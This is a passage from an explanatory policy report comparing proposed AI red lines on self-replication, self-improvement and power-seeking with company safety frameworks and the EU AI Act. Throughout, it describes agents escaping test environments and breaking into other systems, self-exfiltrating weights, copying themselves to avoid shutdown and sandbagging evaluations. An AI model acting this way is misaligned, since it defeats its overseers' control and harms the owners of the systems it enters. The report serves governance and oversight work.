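The texts are short, and small changes in wording alter what they would forbid. The table also includes *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, which the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group concerned with extreme risks, published in 2026. The declaration's "No Reckless Architectures" clause covers the same behaviours.

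| Text | Copying | Improvement | Power or resources | Role of human permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDAIS, Beijing | No ability to copy itself | No ability to improve itself or create systems of similar or greater ability | No actions that unduly increase power and influence | Needs explicit approval and assistance (copying and improvement) |
| Global Call, examples | No system capable of replicating | No system capable of significantly improving itself | No general line | Needs explicit authorisation |
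| World Economic Forum | No autonomous copying | No line | No breaking into computer systems | A human request is no excuse |
| Pro-Human AI Declaration | No design that allows self-replication | No design that allows autonomous self-improvement | No control of weapons of mass destruction | No exception in the clause |

Some proposed lines require "approval and assistance", while others require "authorization". Engineers can build the assistance requirement into a system by withholding something the AI needs, such as a password that a person must type in for each copy. A standing authorisation suits commercial software much better, and investigators can check it against records, but it can become a formality.

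The Beijing line sets no minimum size, so even a slight self-improvement would need a person's approval and help. The Global Call's example covers only "significantly" improving, without defining the term. A developer could also divide a large improvement into many small ones, each below the threshold, unless the rule counted them together. "Significantly" does not apply to copying, so a single replica would be enough to cross the line.

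The Beijing line also covers building a successor, whereas the Global Call's example refers only to systems that improve *themselves*. That wording arguably doesn't cover an AI system that designs and trains a more capable model. A negotiator who started from the Global Call's example would need to add the Beijing clause.

The Pro-Human wording covers systems "designed so that they can" copy themselves. Training can give a model abilities that nobody planned, so a developer whose model turned out to be able to copy itself could claim not to have designed it that way. The Global Call instead says "capable of", which covers such abilities whether or not anyone planned them.

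### Two test cases

Suppose a lawyer asks an AI agent to check 200 contracts. The agent starts twenty helpers, each running the same model, and closes them when the work is done.

On a strict reading of the Beijing line, the agent should not be able to start the twenty helpers, because they are copies, the lawyer approved the job but not the copies, and no person assisted. If the helpers run on a much weaker model, they are neither exact copies nor systems of similar ability, so the line does not apply. Under the Global Call's example, a setting that allows up to twenty helpers could count as explicit authorisation if the agent cannot exceed that limit. Under the World Economic Forum proposal, the lawyer's request is irrelevant, and the answer depends on whether "autonomously" means without supervision or merely without a person performing each step. The Pro-Human clause would bar the product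 if starting a helper counts as self-replication, because the developer built that feature on purpose.

A drafter could avoid most of this trouble by distinguishing a helper that an agent starts on its developer's own servers from a copy on a stranger's computer, which none of the four wordings does. The helper's weights usually stay under the developer's control, and the developer can end every session. A copy on a stranger's computer is much harder to recall.

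In the second case, a concert promoter uses an AI assistant to answer questions about tickets. When a popular show goes on sale, ordinary scaling software rents thirty extra servers and starts a copy of the assistant on each. Whether this breaks the Beijing line depends on what counts as the "AI system". If the term covers only the assistant, the system did not copy itself, because other software did the copying. If it also covers the scaling software, the system copied itself under a standing permission and without human assistance.

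Now suppose the assistant manages the servers and does the copying itself. The Beijing line on power then also becomes relevant. Renting thirty servers within the promoter's budget would hardly be an undue gain in power, but keeping them after the rush, or raising its own spending limit to pay for them, might be. The Global Call's example lines leave resource acquisition largely uncovered. If the assistant exceeded its budget to rent servers but never put a copy on them, it would break none of those lines, as long as someone could still shut it down.

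### Is the power-seeking line workable?

In their March 2025 World Economic Forum article, Russell and his co-authors set out what makes a red line effective and enforceable. The forbidden behaviour should be well defined and measurable. A violation should be a severe harm that society plainly finds unacceptable, and the line should hold across contexts, countries and times. Compliance should be hard enough to force better safety engineering, so filtering the system's output should not be enough. They admitted that some of their own lines don't meet these criteria. The one on weapons of mass destruction falls short because what counts as effective advice depends on what the user already knows. They also stressed that listing a line did not mean they wanted it in law.

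Power-seeking is not on their list, and the Beijing version of it does badly on their tests. It depends on the word "unduly", which is not defined. To apply it, someone has to decide how much influence a task justifies, which is the difficulty Azarm and colleagues had when their AI judges flagged too much. Severity is also a problem. An agent that seized control of a power grid would clearly cross the line, but one that gave itself an unnecessary permission on an office server would have done little harm, although both increased their power. The line is also hard to apply across settings, because access that is normal for an agent running a data centre would be alarming for one that schedules meetings. It passes only the last test, since no simple filter could enforce it.

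The organisers' summary made the line vaguer still. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* describes a ban on developing systems that *can* seek power, rather than on the acts themselves. The same paraphrase appears in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, which printed the Venice dialogue's statement in Noema, the magazine of the institute that co-hosted the meeting. Almost any capable agent with an internet connection can seek some power, so such a ban would cover most useful agents.

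A more workable line would name particular acts, such as an agent raising its own spending limit, opening accounts in a false name, granting itself permissions or hiding servers from their owner. Auditors could look for these in ordinary logs. However, a list would omit methods nobody thought of, and influence over people, through persuasion or a trusted position, leaves no comparable log entry. A short list of named acts still seems a better basis for an agreement than the word "unduly", and the general clause could stay as a statement of purpose.

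The red line on self-replication works better because investigators can establish whether a working copy exists, and because an agent that spreads to other people's computers without permission is unacceptable almost anywhere. It still needs an exception for authorised copying.

### Behaviour lists or a ban on superintelligence?

Some people who want strict limits on AI think these lists focus on the wrong thing. They are more concerned about superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in almost every field. When the Global Call appeared, critics argued that rules against copying or weapons would do little to restrain a system that outclassed people as thoroughly as people outclass other animals, because it could find a route to power that the rules don't cover. On this view, governments should forbid building such a system. The Future of Life Institute took that position in October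 2025, when its *Prominent scientists faith leaders policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* announced a public call for a ban.

The Global Call's organisers replied that a red line also has to cover the systems that come before superintelligence, so they had included self-improvement. They also had political reasons. They decided against centring the text on human extinction because most of the heads of state and organisations would not have signed it, and they found "losing meaningful human control" more concrete for policymakers. The Global Call describes red lines as the lowest common denominator that states can agree on, which would be hard to claim for a ban on superintelligence.

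The reply about precursors is convincing only if superintelligence arrives through AI systems that improve themselves without permission. A company could instead get there with human researchers, larger computers and AI assistants, and it would not break the Global Call's line as long as it authorised every improvement. Critics also objected that if the line applies only to fully autonomous improvement, a company could have a person approve whatever the AI proposes and might progress almost as fast. The Beijing requirement for human assistance is somewhat stronger, though a person who merely approves each change could claim to have assisted.

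A ban on superintelligence targets the danger directly, but developers cannot be sure how capable a model will be until they have trained it, and by then they may have broken the ban. Regulators would need some earlier sign. One critic suggested measuring how well agents handle long practical tasks, such as running a small business or managing a software project, and setting the limit at a certain level of performance. That limit would cover dangerous systems however developers built them, but it would also cover highly useful products, possibly long before they became dangerous. Governments would also have to agree on the level.

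In practice, a prohibition on superintelligence needs something like the early-warning thresholds from Venice to determine when developers must stop, and a list of forbidden behaviours needs a limit on overall ability to cover dangers that its drafters did not foresee. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* combines the two approaches by opposing both a race to superintelligence and systems that can replicate or improve themselves. If it is not obvious that people could control a highly autonomous system, the declaration also calls for an independent body to review the system before development begins, with the authority to prohibit it.

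## What have AI companies promised to do at these thresholds?

The companies that train the most capable models decide whether to stop at any limits that scientists and campaigners propose. These companies came closest to a common promise in May 2024, when 16 organisations signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The signatories listed in AGORA's copy of the text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai.

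Each signatory agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. According to the UK government, which announced the commitments with South Korea, companies would use the frameworks to explain when severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. In the most extreme circumstances, a company would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if its safeguards could not keep the risk below its thresholds.

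The Seoul promise is formally a red line, because the signatories fixed the response in advance and that response covers training as well as release. But its strictness depends on the framework each company wrote. Companies choose their own thresholds, with advice from governments and others, and judge for themselves whether their safeguards are good enough. The commitments name no particular ability, so a signatory does not need a threshold for self-replication or self-improvement.

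### Anthropic's test for accelerating research

Anthropic published the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026, has no threshold for self-replication. The nearest equivalent to the proposed lines on self-improvement is a threshold for "Automated R&D in key domains", which applies to AI that could take over all the work of a large, leading research team or make that work dramatically faster. The domains include energy, robotics and weapons, but for now Anthropic tests for this ability only in AI research.

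Anthropic's models meet the threshold if they could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which the policy defines as within a factor of five. The threshold is also met if AI progress accelerates dramatically. For this test, Anthropic must see, or expect to see, AI capabilities improving twice as fast as they would without significant help from AI. The new rate must also be double the fastest that Anthropic has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. It must be plausible that automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, so that the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

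Doubling the rate of progress means making two years of baseline progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, so "effective scale" grows by a factor of 9. Over two years it grows by a factor of 9 × 9 = 81, so doubling the rate would mean growing by a factor of about 81 in one year, not 18. Making researchers twice as productive might not be enough, since twice the research effort can yield less than twice the progress.

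The comparison with past progress matters if new ideas are getting harder to find. Suppose progress was ninefold a year at its fastest, but without AI help would by now have slowed to threefold a year. If AI help keeps it at ninefold, AI has doubled the rate of progress, because two years at the slower rate would also bring a ninefold gain (3 × 3 = 9). The threshold is still not met, because progress is no faster than it used to be. A company could therefore come to depend on AI for half of its progress without reaching the threshold. Anthropic revised the policy in July 2026 to settle such cases, reasoning that a steady pace may stay steady. It wanted the threshold to capture "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement" and admitted that this had been hard to define.

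The words "observe or expect" make the test more sensitive because Anthropic can act before faster progress shows up in benchmark results. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a November 2026 filing in which Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

### What Anthropic must do when it gets there

Meeting this threshold does not by itself oblige Anthropic to stop. The company promises to log all critical AI development work and to use AI to search the logs for security threats and for concerning behaviour by staff or AI systems, a state it calls "eyes on everything". It also promises ambitious security research and systematic checks on what its models tend to do. It will report on this work in the Risk Reports it publishes every three to six months.

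Anthropic has also promised that its own staff will become better at finding ways around its safeguards than all the outsiders it rewards for doing so. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* marks this goal as completed in October 2026, nearly three months early. But the goal covered only safeguards against help with chemical and biological weapons, so reaching it is little evidence of whether the company could keep control of automated AI research.

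Anthropic must get an outside review when a Risk Report covers a model past the threshold and the public version leaves out information that a reader would need to judge the risk. The reviewers see a nearly complete version and publish any disagreements, but they cannot block a model. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer make that decision. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for example, agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

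The policy covers autonomy under a separate threshold for misaligned AI systems, those whose aims differ from what their developers intended. It applies to systems with wide access and enough ability to act independently and deceptively that they could plausibly commit sabotage that would make a later global catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic plans to describe these systems' abilities, tendencies and monitoring in its Risk Reports. An agent that smuggled out its own weights might fall under this threshold, but the ability to copy itself would not be enough.

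### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels of ability, High and Critical, for each of three tracked dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model.

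For self-improvement, a model reaches High if its effect is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a highly capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches Critical if it can recursively improve itself, which the framework equates with fully automated AI research. OpenAI accepts as evidence either an agent that outperforms human research scientists or an improvement as large as the step between two of its model generations, o1 and o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. That would be about four weeks, and the pace would have to last for several months.

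OpenAI must have stronger security controls at its High threshold. At its Critical threshold, it must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

OpenAI's Critical level therefore requires a much stronger response than Anthropic's threshold, but it could be reached much later. A threefold increase in the pace of AI progress could be enough to cross Anthropic's threshold, while the speed test for OpenAI's Critical level requires a fivefold increase. At that pace, a company would have only weeks to respond between one generation of models and the next.

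*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* criticises the Critical level for not explaining what would count as a superhuman research scientist. The framework also does not define the safeguards needed at Critical. The halt lasts only until OpenAI specifies them, so it could last for years or end as soon as OpenAI writes a standard it already meets. The same paper points out that self-improvement was the only tracked danger without outside evaluators in GPT-5.5's safety report, whereas several outside bodies tested the model's biological and cyber abilities.

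OpenAI had previously promised not to release any model above "medium" risk. Fortune (2025) reported that under the revised framework, OpenAI might release a model presenting "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one.

In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Its agents had broken into Hugging Face during a test, and its next model, Astra, appeared to be close to the Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited both as reasons for stronger safeguards throughout training.

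By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a safety review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release. OpenAI also said it should train frontier models without live internet access, and that it has teams of its strongest models try to break out. These measures address self-replication more directly than the 2025 framework did. They apply whether or not anyone has shown a model can copy itself, but they offer much less protection once customers run the model as an agent on the open internet.

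### Google DeepMind, Shanghai AI Laboratory, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, as revised in September 2025, has two thresholds for AI research. A model reaches the lower one if people have used it to accelerate AI development and progress has become substantially faster than in the past. It reaches the higher one if it could fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at a roughly comparable cost. Google DeepMind plans to respond with tighter security for the model's weights and a safety case, which it must review before release and before large-scale internal use. Covering internal use is important because a self-improvement loop could run entirely inside a company that had released nothing.

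Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a safety organisation based in Beijing, published the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* in July 2025. It explicitly uses the term "red lines" for intolerable risk, and "yellow lines" for early warnings. A model that crosses a yellow line needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. If it crosses a red line, the developer should suspend development, deployment or both. This resembles the early-warning system that the scientists in Venice had proposed. The laboratory's accompanying risk assessment treated self-replication as a separate danger, alongside uncontrolled AI research.

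Meta's first framework, from February 2025, covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Meta promised to stop development at the highest level of risk in those areas, but set no threshold for replication or AI research. xAI discussed loss of control in its August 2025 framework, but measured it with a test of honesty, which a model could pass while still being able to copy itself. xAI required that a model lie less than half the time on this test before release.

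| Framework | Copying or autonomy | AI research | Planned response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | No line on copying; a threshold for possible sabotage | Replacing all research staff, or doubling the rate of progress | Logging, security research, model checks and reports; no automatic halt |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Copying is under study, with no threshold | High: an engineer's help for every researcher; Critical: fully automated research | High: stronger security; Critical: halt until safeguards are specified |
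| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | No line on copying; levels for reasoning that could undermine human control | Substantial acceleration; automating any AI research team | Tighter security; safety case before release or large-scale internal use |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, July 2025 | Self-replication assessed separately | Uncontrolled AI research assessed separately | Yellow: stronger safeguards; red: suspension |
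| Meta, February 2025 | None | None | Halt only for weapons and cyber risks |
| xAI, August 2025 | Honesty test for loss of control | None | Pass the test before release |

### How replication lost its place

Replication was prominent in the early frameworks. Anthropic's 2023 policy tied stronger safeguards to a model's ability to replicate and adapt on its own. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, counted surviving and replicating with minimal human direction as a sign of the highest level of autonomy. In May 2024, Google DeepMind set a threshold for a model that could acquire resources and use them to run copies of itself on rented hardware.

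Anthropic was the first to retreat, in October 2024, when it turned its replication threshold into a checkpoint. Reaching the checkpoint would lead to more testing and faster preparation but would no longer trigger stronger safeguards automatically. According to the changelog in its current policy, Anthropic had wanted some threshold in place while it worked out what the threats were, but then decided that replication abilities at the level it had first chosen did not justify the stronger safeguards.

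The same revision added a threshold for AI research, because rapid and unpredictable advances could outpace the company's ability to evaluate new risks. In March 2025 Anthropic split that threshold into two, one for fully automating entry-level AI research and one for dramatically accelerating progress. The July 2026 version contains neither the replication checkpoint nor the entry-level threshold. A model that could do all the work of junior researchers but not of senior ones would now reach the AI research threshold only if progress also accelerated dramatically.

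OpenAI moved replication to a lower tier in April 2025. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) lists it among new "research" categories, alongside evading safeguards and preventing shutdown. The Decoder describes these as risks that OpenAI did not yet understand well or could not test adequately, and OpenAI was still developing threat models and tests for them. Self-improvement remained a tracked danger with set responses. The blogger thezvi objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the company was downgrading or excluding key risks. Google DeepMind had dropped its own autonomy threshold in February 2025 and shifted its focus to models that might deceive their overseers.

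The change is defensible because an AI copy that cannot pay for its servers or avoid takedowns does little damage, while automated AI research could increase every other danger at once. But the companies replaced a test with a fairly clear answer with one that depends on estimating how fast AI would have advanced without help from AI, and the developer usually makes that estimate. The companies originally relaxed the threshold because they judged that these abilities were not yet dangerous enough. That judgment needs rechecking because agents have become better at copying themselves since 2024.

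### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable. The commitment did not depend on what other companies did. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced that version with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a complete rewrite that ended the unconditional commitment.

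Anthropic's reason was a collective action problem. If one developer paused to add safeguards while others did not, the least careful companies would set the pace. The company that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research on leading models. Anthropic said this had not happened yet, but was likely enough to prepare for. It now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It writes of the industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

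Anthropic still makes two conditional promises to delay, both for models past the automated-research threshold. The first applies if Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. The second applies if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has good safeguards. It will then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good.

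Neither promise applies when a careless competitor is close behind. Commercial pressure to continue would be strongest in that situation, and Anthropic thinks a unilateral pause would also do the most harm then. Anthropic says in the policy that it would still "strongly consider" pausing. If it continues largely because rivals add similar risks anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board, must approve the decision. The two remaining promises also depend on facts about competitors that Anthropic admits it often won't have.

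Nathan Calvin, a campaigner for AI regulation, listed the rewrite among his reasons to doubt Anthropic's commitment to safety, because it abandoned unilateral promises to slow down or stop. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded by listing decisions that had disadvantaged the company, such as delaying its Mythos model and supporting export controls, as thezvi recounts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Those decisions are evidence that Anthropic will sometimes accept losses for safety, but they don't replace the old pledge, which let competitors and governments know in advance what the company would do.

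Any company that believes its rivals are less careful could make Anthropic's argument, and most could believe that. OpenAI's exception for rival releases follows similar reasoning. If every developer reserves the right to continue because the others might, nobody stops, even if all of them would prefer to. Anthropic accepts this, and says the best solution would be for third parties to govern all the leading developers and decide whether their safety arguments are adequate. For now, its policy is in tension with the promise it signed at Seoul, which the UK government described without any exception for competition.

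### Waiting periods and shared thresholds

In November 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* called for legislation that would include "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reported that he recommended a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a new frontier model to improve later ones. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait, which it may lengthen over time.

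A waiting period is easier to apply than the automated-research threshold, because it starts when training ends and nobody has to estimate how much AI has accelerated progress. But Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He imagines six generations of models between the start of runaway self-improvement and a dangerous level of ability. Six waits of 14 days would add only 12 weeks, while waits of 60 to 90 days would add roughly 12 to 18 months. These figures may overstate the delay, because the promise covers only the new model, so Anthropic could continue its research with older ones. Anthropic also describes the wait as an experiment, so it has not committed to keeping it.

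OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from the same month, proposes common thresholds for all developers, who would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before crossing each one. OpenAI suggests setting the thresholds mainly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. To cross the first threshold, a developer would have to show that people can still monitor the model, for example by detecting bad intentions in its reasoning.

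OpenAI complained that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether its competitors follow comparable standards. A common measure would help, but perplexity measures general ability. Two models with the same score could differ greatly in their ability to copy themselves or run a research project, depending on their later training and tools. The "other evaluations" would therefore have to cover the behaviours that the Beijing scientists wanted to forbid.

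## What do existing laws require?

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 deals more directly than most laws with AI systems that copy or improve themselves. It requires developers of the most capable models to manage the risk of this behaviour but does not ban it.

The Act mentions self-replication in recital 110, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede its binding articles. The passage, reproduced in the European Commission's *Recital 110*, lists dangers that "international approaches" had already identified. These include chemical weapons, cyberattacks and models "making copies of themselves or 'self-replicating' or training other models". The phrase "training other models" is broad, since developers routinely use a large model to help train a smaller one. The recital does not mention resource acquisition, but it treats a model's autonomy and access to tools as factors that affect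 the risk.

The EU bans some kinds of AI outright. Since 2 December 2026, it has prohibited the sale and use in the EU of AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent (The Brussels Times, *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*, 2026). Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover. Developers who break the rules on general-purpose models face a lower maximum of €15 million or 3 per cent (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026).

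### Duties on the most capable models

Article 55 of the Act sets duties for providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A systemic risk is one that comes specifically from the capabilities of the most advanced models and could have a significant effect across the EU. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The experts who led the drafting of the accompanying Code of Practice assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. In a statement reprinted in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years.

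Article 55 requires developers to evaluate their models, including through adversarial testing (trying to make them misbehave). Developers must also assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model and its hardware against attack, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 114* reproduces another explanatory paragraph, which calls for evaluation particularly before a model first goes on the market. None of these provisions sets a level of replication ability at which a developer must stop.

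The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, sets out one voluntary way to meet these duties. Developers can comply with the Act by other means, and following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

### Loss of control in the Code

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio et al., 2025) defines loss of control as the risk of "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". It lists self-replication, self-improvement, power-seeking and "autonomously creating or improving AI models or AI systems" as possible causes. The last of these includes building a successor, which the Global Call's example arguably leaves out.

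The Code requires every signatory to assess the risk of loss of control, even if early tests of its model look reassuring. The same requirement applies to three other risks: weapons of mass destruction, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

The Code separately lists the capabilities that could give rise to systemic risks. One entry covers the ability to self-replicate, self-improve or modify the environment in which the model runs. Others cover automating AI research, operating autonomously and evading human oversight. The Code also has separate lists of propensities, including power-seeking and collusion with other AI systems, and of circumstances, such as access to computing power. A developer that finds one of these capabilities is only required to analyse it.

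### What happens to a model that can copy itself

Suppose a company that has signed the Code is preparing to release a new model. Testers tell the model to copy itself to another machine on a simulated network, and it succeeds in 12 of 20 attempts. It has never tried to do this without being told to.

The company must first describe how the ability could lead to loss of control. In one scenario, a criminal tells the model to spread. In another, the model copies itself during an office task because it expects someone to shut it down.

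The company must then test the model more thoroughly. Its testers must use state-of-the-art methods to bring out the model's full ability, with tools comparable to those that future users or criminals would have. They must also reduce the chance that the model deliberately underperforms. Independent evaluators must normally test it too, unless the company has looked for qualified ones and found none. Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations. Finally, the company estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, either as a number or as a label such as "moderate".

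The company has the most freedom when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. It must define measurable tiers of risk based on what the model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. For example, a model might reach the first tier by copying itself on instruction, the second by finding and paying for a machine without help, and the third by keeping its copies running while responders try to remove them. If the company judged the risk acceptable below the second tier, it could release a model that had reached only the first, provided it left a suitable safety margin. A more cautious competitor could set its limit at the first tier and hold back a model with identical test results.

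Both companies could be following the Code, as long as each could justify its choice to the AI Office. Each would also have to estimate when one of its future models might exceed the highest tier that any of its models had reached. The Code therefore requires each company to draw its own lines and explain them to a regulator, but it does not set a common red line.

If the company finds the risk unacceptable, it must not continue developing, releasing or using the model until it has made the risk acceptable. Unlike the policies of Anthropic and OpenAI, this duty contains no exception for a company whose competitors are less careful. A company could try to write such an exception into its acceptance criteria, but it would then have to explain why the resulting risk was acceptable.

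If the company decides that it needs more safeguards, it could train the model to refuse requests to copy itself, monitor what the model does, or limit access to vetted customers. The Code also treats a model that steals its own weights as an insider threat, like a dishonest employee. The company should keep a register of every place where it stores unreleased weights, set up alerts for copying to unmanaged devices, and run models inside sandboxes, which are isolated environments meant to keep software from reaching other systems. It may use different security measures if they achieve the same purpose.

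These security duties end when a developer publishes the weights. They also don't apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights are already public. These exemptions make sense for theft but are less helpful against replication, since published weights are the easiest for an agent to copy. The developer must therefore address the replication risk in its risk assessment before publishing the weights.

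By the time the model goes on the market, the AI Office should normally have a report explaining why the company considers the risk acceptable and what could change that conclusion. The report must include at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation, so that officials can see what the model did as well as how it scored. It must also describe how the company uses the model to develop other models, and how it plans to improve the model over the next six months, including by using AI. These descriptions would give regulators some warning of a self-improvement loop.

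If the released model copies its weights out of secure storage, the company must send the AI Office an initial report within five days of learning that its model was involved in this serious security breach. The same deadline applies if the company only suspects that its model was involved, provided the suspicion is reasonably likely to be right. The company must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

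The Code's definition of self-exfiltration covers access to the weights or their transfer from secure storage, so it applies even if the stolen copy never runs. An agent that installs a different, openly published model on a stranger's server has not exfiltrated its own weights, but the company might still have to report the break-in as a cyberattack. If the sandbox blocks the attempt, the company can treat it as a near miss, which may require it to revise its risk assessment but does not trigger the five-day deadline.

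| Behaviour | Where it appears in the Code | When the developer must report it |
|---|---|---|
| Copying itself | Source of risk; self-exfiltration is also an insider threat | Within 5 days, if the weights leave secure storage in a serious breach |
| Self-improvement | Source of risk, alongside automated AI research | No deadline unless it leads to a serious incident |
| Taking resources | Power-seeking is a source of risk | Within 5 days for a serious cyberattack, or 15 days for serious harm to property |

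The incident-reporting rules are much better suited to copying than to self-improvement, because a theft of weights happens at a particular moment, while AI could gradually take over a company's research without any single event that the company would have to report.

### Who signed the Code and who refused

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed the Code, as Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) notes. xAI signed the Safety and Security chapter, according to the Commission's list as quoted by AI for Less Suffering. Meta refused in July 2025. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, objected that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

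A company that refuses to sign must still comply with Article 55, and must find another way to show that it assesses and reduces systemic risks. Signing helps regulators because signatories have accepted a definition of loss of control and a timetable for reporting it. With other companies, the AI Office may first have to argue about what the Act's more general wording requires.

### What the Commission has done since August 2026

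The duties on general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate models and fine developers. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could also restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

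The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions about Article 55 for companies whose models posed systemic risks. According to Arab48, more than 30 companies received requests, some of them Chinese. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* describes the requests as the end of a very cooperative period of supervision. The office also opened a channel for whistleblowers.

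Officials then turned to the summer's incidents, in which agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had left their test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. On 9 October the Commission convened a special meeting of its scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts. The panel contributed to questions for the two companies. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* explains that the AI Office asked about every containment breach by a model, any effects on the EU, and the changes the companies had since made.

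Both companies had reported incidents. But Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said that the reports did not give the European Commission an overall picture and that it had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies were sometimes unaware of what their own agents were doing (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). This seriously weakens the five-day rule, because the five days start only when a company becomes aware that its model was involved.

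In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the companies' replies. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* noted that the Commission had not fined either company.

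The AI Office may also lack the staff to check the companies' answers in depth. In 2025 the Code's chairs urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people and complained that nobody at the office was responsible for following frontier AI developments. By November 2026 the office was at least studying these developments, and it briefed its Advisory Forum on capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

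### Does the Act cover a model before release?

The summer's incidents happened during testing. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Recital 111*, excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* reported that some legal experts considered the Act inapplicable to the incidents for this reason.

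A Commission official took a different view, saying that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing but that the Act would apply once a model left the test environment and affected the EU market, as had happened with Hugging Face. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* notes that this broad interpretation could lead to the first legal clashes between the Commission and the companies.

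The Commission could also point to Article 55, which requires developers to assess risks that may arise from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. The Code asks signatories to manage risks throughout a model's life, including before release. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission might treat the escapes as failures of risk assessment during internal research. The companies could reply that Article 55 cannot impose duties for a model that the Act's definition excludes. The wording supports both sides, and only a court can settle the question.

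Even the official's interpretation would leave self-improvement largely uncovered. Suppose a company used an unreleased model to design a better one, which then designed a third. If all three stayed on the company's computers, nothing would have escaped to affect the EU market. If the company later released the third model, it would have to report to the AI Office how it had developed that model, but only after the self-improvement had taken place.

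### The American state laws

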